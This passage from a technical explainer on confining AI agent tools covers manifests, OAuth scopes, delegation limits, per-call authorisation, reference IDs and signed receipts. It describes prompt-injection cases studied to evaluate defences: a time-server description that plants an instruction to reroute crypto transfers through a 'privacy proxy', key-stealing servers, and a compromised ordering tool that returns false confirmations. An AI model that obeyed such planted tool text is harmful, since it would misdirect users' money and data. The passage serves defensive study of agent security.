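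2. If the host asks for a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run.
3. Otherwise, AgentBound starts the server in a container that has no privileges and adds only what the user has granted. It attaches the folder, passes in any approved environment variables and sets firewall rules for the approved addresses.

If M is everything the manifest allows and G is everything the user grants, then

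**what the service can reach = M ∩ G**

A developer can list fixed permissions in the manifest in advance, such as the address of the only website a server contacts. But the user has to approve a permission every time if it varies, such as access to a different folder for each task.

The server's code needs no changes, but Docker, the Linux kernel and the Python or JavaScript runtime all have to work correctly, so they belong to the trusted computing base. At start-up, the container downloads the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, and package managers can run a package's own installation script. During those few seconds, a malicious script might be able to read the attached folders and send their contents anywhere.

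### Tests with developers and malicious servers

Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 of the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in another directory, PulseMCP; the other four didn't download properly. Of these manifests, 83.1% included permission to access the network, 79.6% to read environment variables, 74.1% to read files and 49.3% to write them. A correct manifest for most popular servers, then, allows access to both files and the network, so the protection depends on which folder and address the user picks.

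The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers and asked whether they were correct and complete. Of the 25 who replied, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it when the study ended. The published figure of 80.9% correct without changes is 17 out of the 21 who reached a verdict, so one more rejection would have lowered it to 77%.

No developer reported a missing capability, but the researchers found some when they wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the same servers. The generated manifest matched the handwritten one exactly for 28 servers. For the other 20, the models left out 23 capabilities in total and added six unnecessary ones. Bühler and colleagues also report an agreement rate of over 96%, but this counts every capability in the vocabulary for every server, including easy cases, such as a database server not needing Bluetooth.

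The security test of AgentBound used a purpose-built server that steals the private key for remote logins, and 14 malicious servers from public collections. AgentBound stopped the key theft. It also stopped eight of the 14 completely and part of a ninth, which combined several attacks. A fake Google Maps server failed because its hidden address wasn't on the list of approved destinations.

The remaining five attacks either stayed within the server's permissions or worked only on the model. One came from a server that tells the time. Its description included an instruction to send all cryptocurrency transfers through a "privacy proxy", and the model would then have made the transfers with a different, legitimate tool. A server can do this without file or network access.

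The researchers wrote some of the manifests by hand during testing, and one researcher played the user who gives consent. The results therefore show what carefully chosen permissions can stop, and permissions chosen by ordinary users may stop less.

AgentBound added little delay. Common operations, such as reading a file, took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. Starting a server took up to about 0.4 seconds longer.

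### What if the manifest is wrong?

A manifest is part of a tool's specification, so it can be misspecified like any other part. One that is too broad may give the service access it doesn't need, and one that is too narrow may withhold access its job requires.

A user can correct an overly broad manifest by granting fewer permissions than it lists. One developer in the AgentBound study pointed out that the generated manifest included permission to read files, although the server only contacted web services. A user could have refused that permission without losing any functionality. But a user who approves everything gets no warning, because a service with too much access still works normally.

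If a manifest omits a permission the service needs, the user can't add it, because AgentBound refuses any permission outside the manifest. This usually causes a visible failure, which is safer than silent exposure, but the failure may come late. Suppose the rate service's developer forgot to declare its backup source of market data. Everything works until the main source goes down, and then the assistant can't pay any foreign bills. Developers who have had complaints like this may declare more than they need next time. Some of Bühler and colleagues' respondents suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones, which would let a user accept or refuse the backup source knowing what it was for.

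Another safeguard is to compare the manifest with what the server does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a program that looks for risky capabilities and recommends restrictions, and tests it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. A keyword search of the code found capabilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones, because the search didn't support JavaScript. Running the servers in a sandbox and recording their activity raised an alarm for all nine.

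That second result looks better than it is. Five of the JavaScript servers got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, even though their flaws ranged from outdated packages to misleading names. The monitor may have been recording activity that any JavaScript server would produce, and the test included no harmless servers to check this. A manifest built from such recordings would probably be too broad.

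Manifests also grow too broad over time. *MCP-38* describes servers that request permissions for new features and keep them after those features are removed.

### Permissions for a remote service

The user's operating system can't restrict a program on a bank's computer. For remote services, permissions take the form of access tokens, which are credentials that a program attaches to its requests. MCP bases its rules on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act for them without giving it their password. For the payment service, the process is roughly as follows:

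1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The payment service refuses it and names an authorisation server, which issues tokens for the service.
2. The assistant asks the authorisation server for a token that is valid only at this payment service. It lists the scopes it wants, which are named permissions such as `payments:create`.
3. The user logs in and agrees.
4. The authorisation server issues the token, and the assistant attaches it to each later request.

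Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the current rules, from the 28 July 2026 revision, and its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds more security requirements. The rules vary in strength.

| Rule | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| Support authorisation at all | Optional |
| Use the OAuth process, if a remote server supports authorisation | Recommended |
| Use the OAuth process for local servers that communicate by stdio | Advised against, since these take credentials from the environment |
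| Name the server for which the client wants a token | Required |
| Reject tokens issued for a different server | Required |
| Never pass a client's token on to another service | Required |
| Request only the scopes an operation needs | Recommended |
| Issue tokens that expire quickly | Recommended |

Separate tokens for each service contain a fault well because the protection doesn't depend on the faulty service. Suppose a remote rate service mistakenly forwards the assistant's token to the payment service. The payment service should still reject the token because it was issued for the rate service. Money is at risk only if the payment service also fails to check which service the token was issued for.

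Scopes are less reliable because a token can end up with more of them than a request needs. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses it and names the missing scope. The client then asks for a new token that combines the new scope with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it may need again. An assistant that starts with permission to check the balance and later needs to make a payment ends up with a token for both, so even a request for the balance then carries a token that allows payments. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client starts by asking for every scope the server lists.

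The user's consent can also go out of date. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that OAuth records consent once, when the user grants access, but the agent may use the token hundreds of calls later for something the user never imagined. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, but it doesn't help with a token the agent misuses an hour after getting it.

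These tokens mostly limit the caller. A narrow token prevents a confused assistant from asking the payment service for too much, but it doesn't restrict faulty code inside the payment service. If an outside company runs that service and pays through the user's bank, the service's own token at the bank limits the damage its faults can do. MCP requires this token to be separate from the assistant's, but the bank decides how narrow its scopes can be. If the bank offers only full access, a faulty payment service can empty the account.

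Many remote MCP servers don't yet restrict access at all. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% let anyone call their tools. OAuth protected 30.45%, and fixed keys or tokens protected the other 29%. Most of the open servers that the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

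They also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one. All 119 let unknown clients register automatically, and outsiders could test them from start to finish, so the result may not apply to a bank that approves each client by hand. Some of the flaws probably arose because MCP's first version, from November 2024, had no authorisation requirements for remote servers, and the rules have changed several times since.

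### Passing on less authority

An assistant may delegate part of its work to another agent, which then calls services of its own. If each agent passes on its full authority, a fault at the end of the chain can do as much damage as one at the start. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system in which delegation can reduce authority but never increase it.

Each agent or service in the chain has a scope with four parts. R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the kinds of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions that nobody may combine in one session. When one party delegates to another, a trusted program combines the first party's scope with the scope for the second party's role:

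**S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

An agent that passes a task on can remove permissions or forbid more combinations, but it can't loosen the limits it was given. Budgets also carry over, so if the user allows one irreversible action and the assistant uses it to pay the supplier, an agent further down the chain can't make a second payment.

From these rules, Muruaga proves that the resources within reach never increase from one party to the next. The proof assumes that the trusted program does the narrowing, that every party inherits what earlier ones have used of the budget, and that each resource has the same risk score throughout the chain. The resources within reach can stay the same, however. If the second party's role has the same scope as the first's, delegation adds no protection.

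The threat model assumes that an attacker fully controls at most one party, either an agent or a tool server. The programs that check identities, apply the policy, handle approvals and keep the log must be trustworthy. The one-party limit is fairly realistic for ordinary faults. If three tools are drawn at random, the chance that at least one is inconsistent is roughly 30%, but the chance that two or more are is only about 3.5%. The real chance of two or more is probably higher, because services can share a faulty library or a careless developer.

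If two parties are faulty, each is still bound by its own limits, but together they can reach everything that either can reach. Muruaga's proof about forbidden pairs still holds within a session. But the system doesn't track actions across sessions, so one party could read a confidential file in one session and the other could send out its contents in a later one.

Muruaga tested the system by inserting an attacker's tool call into an agent's work after its first legitimate call, which simulates a compromised model.

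| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending data or money out, in four AgentDojo settings | 75–100% | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing something, such as a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Much of this protection came from the list of forbidden pairs, which has to be complete. On InjecAgent, a benchmark also used to evaluate ACE, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of them succeeded. Of the 510 attacks in which a single permitted action causes the harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list. In ordinary use, the agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points if a simulated person approved risky actions and by 13.9 points if the system refused them.

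These tests compromise the model, not a tool server. The system checks only requests between the agent and the tools, so a host would still need containers for its local services.

### Allowing a tool and allowing a call

Most of InjecAgent's remaining attacks succeeded because the agent was allowed to use the tool and the system didn't check the values in the call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that software for building agents often fails to separate the decision to allow a tool from the decision to allow a particular call. An assistant with a payment tool can make payments, but each payment needs a separate decision about whether the amount and account are allowed.

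Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents to see whether anything checks the values in a model's tool call before the call runs. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent gets, but none checks by default whether the values are authorised. Stripe's toolkit also works with restricted keys, which can limit an agent to certain kinds of operation, but within those limits the toolkit forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

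To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a request to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. The format was valid, so LangChain made the change, on a simulated payment system. The same request failed under ScopeGate, a small program that applies five rules to every call:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as the recipient's account, must be on an approved list.
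3. An amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A payment must carry an idempotency key, a code that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request.
5. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in ScopeGate itself.

In the tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised requests in a fixed set and all 29 from a model that was told why its earlier attempts had failed. It allowed all ten legitimate requests. The tests also showed that an early version mistakenly accepted the value NaN ("not a number") as an amount. Every comparison with NaN is false, so a program that only rejects amounts above the ceiling lets NaN through.

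ScopeGate's threat model assumes the tools are trustworthy but the model is not. ScopeGate's ceiling still helps against a faulty rate service, as the host's 1,150-dollar limit did, because a wrong rate leads to a wrong amount in the payment request.

The approved list also has to come from a person or system that the model can't influence, or the account number on a forged invoice could end up on it. Somebody at the firm therefore has to enter each new supplier, an inconvenience that firms are used to.

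A host can tie a permission to the specific call it approved. In *AgentCap* (2026), the agent proposes a call and states its purpose, and a policy program issues a signed token if the call passes its checks. The token is valid only for a particular action, resource, purpose, agent and session, and it expires after a short time or a set number of calls. A gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the server. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether an agent should get a new capability, but each call that uses the capability must still pass ordinary checks, including checks on the remaining budget.

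### Counting what the rate service can reach

Suppose the rate service runs on the user's machine and starts trying to reach everything it can. The table compares which of six resources it can reach under four arrangements. To "reach" a resource means to be able to read, change or contact it.

| Resource | User's privileges | Manifest, broad grant | Manifest, narrow grant | Grant for one `get_rate` call |
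| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market-data provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invoice folder | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| User's other files | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Other internet addresses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payment service's key, in an environment variable | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **6** | **5** | **2** | **1** |

Both middle columns use the same manifest, which allows network access and writing files. In the broad grant, the user approves the whole home folder and any internet address, perhaps just to get the assistant working. The manifest then protects only the payment key, because it doesn't allow access to environment variables. That protection is lost if one of the user's files also contains a copy of the key. In the narrow grant, the user approves only the reports folder and the provider's address. The manifest then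 keeps four resources away from the service, but three of those protections depend on the user's choices.

The difference between two and one comes from the service's second tool. AgentBound's permissions apply to a whole server for as long as it runs, so the service can change the saved reports when it should only be looking up a rate. A grant for one call leaves out the reports folder because `get_rate` doesn't use it. A token like AgentCap's isn't enough, because it covers only the call. The host also needs a container that has only that call's permissions, which it destroys afterwards.

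Starting a container for every call would add a few tenths of a second on the machines in the AgentBound tests, which hardly matters for an assistant that pays a few bills a day. Asking the user to approve every call would be a bigger problem, so the host would need a rule that creates each grant automatically. If that rule gives every call the same broad access, the total goes back up to five.

The market-data provider stays on the list in every arrangement because the service can't do its job without it.

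## What harm can a faulty service do within its permissions?

A rate service that can reach nothing except its market-data provider can still return the wrong rate. Permissions limit which resources a service can use, but not what it does with the ones it needs. In the bill-paying assistant, the remaining harm can take four forms:

- The rate service returns 1.11, which is a valid number but the wrong one.
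- The payment service reports that it has paid the supplier, but the money went to another account or never left.
- The payment service sells the supplier's bank details, which it needs for the transfer.
- Any of the services stops answering, or refuses only some requests, such as payments to one supplier.

AgentBound confines each server to its granted permissions, but Bühler and colleagues write that it "cannot prevent attacks that do not violate the declared policy". In their tests, one attack got past it by exploiting a flaw in a WeChat server that let text in a request become part of a database command. The server needs its database for ordinary work, so its permissions allowed the access.

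*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that runs an agent and checks each proposed tool call against a policy. According to the paper, the program can't guarantee that an external service will behave correctly once a request has been authorised.

### An order that goes to the wrong address

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, March 2026) suggests that an agent's own record of its work can reveal this kind of harm. The framework defines an action as secure if it meets four conditions. The agent must still be pursuing the user's task, and the action must serve that task. The instructions behind the action must come from an authorised source, or the action must at least serve the task. Data must go only to permitted recipients.

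The first condition depends on the trajectory, which is the list of the agent's actions and the replies it received. The function H(Tr, o) returns 1 if trajectory Tr is consistent with the user's objective o, and 0 otherwise. Siu and colleagues treat H as an ideal judge, which real systems can only approximate.

Siu and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that calls a tool named `place_order` with the correct arguments. The tool's compromised code sends the order to an attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. They argue that the false confirmation corrupts the trajectory, which makes the harm detectable through H.

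That doesn't follow if the confirmation looks exactly like a real one. The agent makes the same request and receives the same reply in both cases, so

**Tr(honest) = Tr(compromised) ⇒ H(Tr(honest), o) = H(Tr(compromised), o)**

H must either return 1 and miss the theft, or return 0 and also reject every genuine order. A more capable judge would have the same problem, because the information it needs isn't in the trajectory. The user asked for the order and the shop may receive the address, so the other three conditions also hold, and the action is secure by the framework's definition.

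The claim is right in a narrower set of cases, such as when the false confirmation contains a mistake, like the attacker's address, or when a later reply contradicts it. For example, if the agent asks the courier where the parcel is going, the answer could expose the fraud, but only if it comes from a system that the compromised tool doesn't control. Even then, the answer arrives after the order.

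Likewise, asking the payment service again whether it paid the supplier adds little. A separate, read-only connection to the bank account or a message from the supplier would be better evidence.

Siu and colleagues leave refusals out of their framework because they think ordinary system-level measures largely deal with them. This is reasonable for the rate service, since the host can set a time limit and then query another provider. It is less reasonable for a payment service that stops responding halfway through a transfer, because it is unclear to the host whether the money was sent.

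### Sending less data

A service can't misuse data it never receives. The payment service needs the supplier's account details and the amount, but not the full invoice, which lists everything the firm bought.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) presents a system that replaces sensitive data with reference IDs. Suppose an agent has to read an invoice and email it to a manager. A trusted program called the gateway stores the invoice and gives the model an ID, such as `INV_42`, with a short summary of the vendor, amount and due date. The model plans using the ID. If the policy allows the email, a second trusted program, the executor, swaps the ID for the real invoice and calls the email service.

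The email service therefore receives the whole invoice. Reference IDs protect data from the model, and from other agents and memory that the model writes to, but not from the service that receives the data. Each ID carries a list of permitted destinations, which limits the services that can receive the data. If the model mistakenly puts `INV_42` in a request to the rate service, the executor won't replace it with the invoice.

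Ma and Schmid tested this on 496 attack scenarios from AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks in multi-agent systems. They used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model.

| Where private data appeared | Without protection | With SecureClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages between agents | 92.7% | 0.2% |
| Shared memory | 51.6% | 0% |
| Final answers | 33.5% | 3.0% |

These are large improvements, but none of the figures covers what an outside service does with data after receiving it.

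The gateway also has to recognise which fields are sensitive. In tests where it overlooked a random 1% of them, protected data leaked in 3.6% of attack scenarios. When it overlooked 20%, data leaked in 17.1%. Mistakenly protecting up to 20% of the harmless fields caused no leaks and hardly changed how many tasks the agent completed.

The summaries also release some information. In tests on pairs of inputs that differed in one secret, changing a bank account number never changed the summary, but changing the plain-text name of the other party to a transaction always did.

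To prevent the payment service from receiving the invoice, the host has to send only the fields that a transfer requires. It can do this without reference IDs if the payment tool's input format is narrow enough.

### Approving an exact action

SecureClaw also separates proposing an action from carrying it out. A payment would go through these steps:

1. The model proposes a payment of 1,100 dollars to the supplier.
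2. The gateway adds details such as the user and the session, and writes the complete request ρ in a fixed format, Canon(ρ).
3. The gateway computes a fingerprint, **h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ))**, using a secret key k that the model doesn't have.
4. A policy program approves or refuses the request and ties its decision to h.
5. The executor computes h again from the request it is about to send. It proceeds only if the approval matches, is recent and hasn't been used before. For some actions, the user must also have confirmed.

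If anything changes the amount or the recipient after step 4, the fingerprint changes and the approval no longer matches.

In a small payment test, Ma and Schmid tried to raise an approved payment from $100 to $10,000, redirect it, forge an approval and reuse an old one. The executor blocked all four attempts and allowed the legitimate payment. With the executor's checks switched off, all four succeeded.

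On the 2,000 attacks in Agent Security Bench, the full system reduced the success rate from 91.7% to zero. It also allowed none of them with four other models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. On AgentDojo, the success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, or four attacks out of 629. In all four, the policy permitted the action, but the recipient or object was wrong. The system also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%. CaMeL stopped every attack in the same comparison but completed only 29.9% of ordinary tasks.

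These attacks all come from the agent's side. The proof that only approved actions take place also assumes that two requests to the same service have the same effect if their fixed-format text is the same. A faulty payment service can break that assumption by receiving an approved request for 1,100 dollars and paying twice, or by adding an undocumented fee. In the shopping example, the executor would forward exactly the order that the user wanted, and the compromised tool would then redirect it.

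A preview could reveal more if the service had to contribute to it. For example, the host could require the payment service to quote the total cost, including fees, before the executor commits the payment. An honest quote would expose an undocumented fee, but a malicious service could quote one amount and charge another.

### Signed receipts

When a payment goes wrong, the firm needs reliable evidence of what each party did. The agent's log is weak evidence because the software that made the mistake may also have written the log. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a call sign a receipt for it.

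In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service handles the call and then writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, whether the call succeeded, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and adds it to a public log. Independent witnesses confirm the state of the log, so nobody can alter an entry later without detection. The owner can find the receipts for a given agent, check their signatures and decrypt their contents.

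Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt, because neither has the service's signing key. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and checking one about 0.28.

The protocol is designed to guard against a dishonest agent or operator, with the services as witnesses. It assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. If every service colludes with the operator, they can sign a false but consistent history.

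One honest service may still not be enough, because it can report only what it observed. An honest file service can show that the assistant read the invoice, but it has no evidence about the transfer. The supplier's bank would be a much better source for that. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action, but gives no formal guarantee for this method.

The compromised `place_order` tool could also sign a receipt that falsely records a successful order. When the goods fail to arrive, a customer who has kept the original confirmation can show that its hash matches the one in the receipt, so the shop can't plausibly deny having sent the confirmation.

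Missing receipts are harder to interpret. A faulty service might never publish one, or the log's operator might omit some from search results. Sello can prove that a receipt is in the log, but not that the owner has received every receipt. Figuera also puts adoption in 2026 at zero, since services have little reason to sign receipts.

### Asking more than one service

The host can detect a wrong answer before acting on it by asking a second service and comparing the two. Suppose each of two rate services is wrong 1% of the time. The chance that both are wrong is

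**P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)**

If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. But if they share some data, so that the second is wrong half the time when the first is, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is 50 times higher.

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost was a major obstacle, and people have begun experimenting again now that language models make programs cheap to write. Versions written by the same model would probably share some of its mistakes.

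*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it with each other. The program analysed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

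Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs of versions offered almost no protection. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

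Different programmers often made the same mistake. For example, four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the 45 faults found involved two or more of the programs.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had at most 1,004 lines. It counted a version as failing if any of 241 output values was wrong, so two versions that failed together may have given different wrong answers, which comparing their outputs would have revealed. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that using several versions never helps, only that it may improve reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently.

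Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli also questioned the independence assumption, arguing in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify it for software that must almost never fail.

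For exchange rates, where the data comes from matters at least as much as who wrote the code. Comparing two providers that use the same market feed can reveal a misplaced decimal point in one provider's rates, but it won't reveal an error in the feed, because both will repeat it.

Asking a second service the same question, like retrying a call in ToolGate, suits tools that read data but not tools that make payments. It also gives the data to another company. That hardly matters for two currency codes, but it would expose every invoice to a second company if the tool reads invoices.

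### What would catch a rate of 1.11?

The 1.11 has the right format and passes the host's 2% check, so the assistant overpays by 10 dollars. The four remedies would affect this payment as follows:

| Remedy | What happens | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the rate service only two currency codes | The firm overpays | None, since the service needs nothing else |
| Approve the exact payment first | The executor pays exactly $1,110, as approved | Some ordinary tasks fail |
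| Get a signed receipt from the rate service | The firm overpays but can later prove what the service returned | The service has to adopt the protocol |
| Compare with a second rate service | The host stops the payment | Another provider, and delays when the two disagree |

Withholding the supplier's identity and the invoice amount from a rate service helps slightly, because the service then can't inflate the rate only for large invoices or for a supplier it is colluding with.

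Only the second rate service catches the error before the payment. Honest providers may quote slightly different rates, so the host has to allow some difference. If the second service returns 1.10 and the host allows 0.5% either side, it accepts rates from 1.0945 to 1.1055 and rejects 1.11, which a 1% allowance would accept. The largest possible overpayment falls from 22 dollars under the 2% check to 5.50 dollars, provided the second service is right.

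The host still doesn't know which service is wrong, so a person has to investigate. A third service could settle most disagreements by majority vote. If each service is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. That is roughly three times the 0.01% chance that both are wrong when there are only two services, but the assistant can usually continue without a person.

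Whether a second rate service is worth paying for depends on the size of the invoices. Suppose each service is wrong 1% of the time and every error costs the firm 10 dollars. With one service, the average loss is 10 cents per invoice. With two, about 2% of payments stop for review. If each review takes five minutes at 30 dollars an hour, reviews cost 5 cents per invoice, so the second service saves money only if each request costs less than about 5 cents. On invoices for 100,000 euros, the same error costs 1,000 dollars and the average loss is 10 dollars per invoice, so the second service would easily pay for itself.
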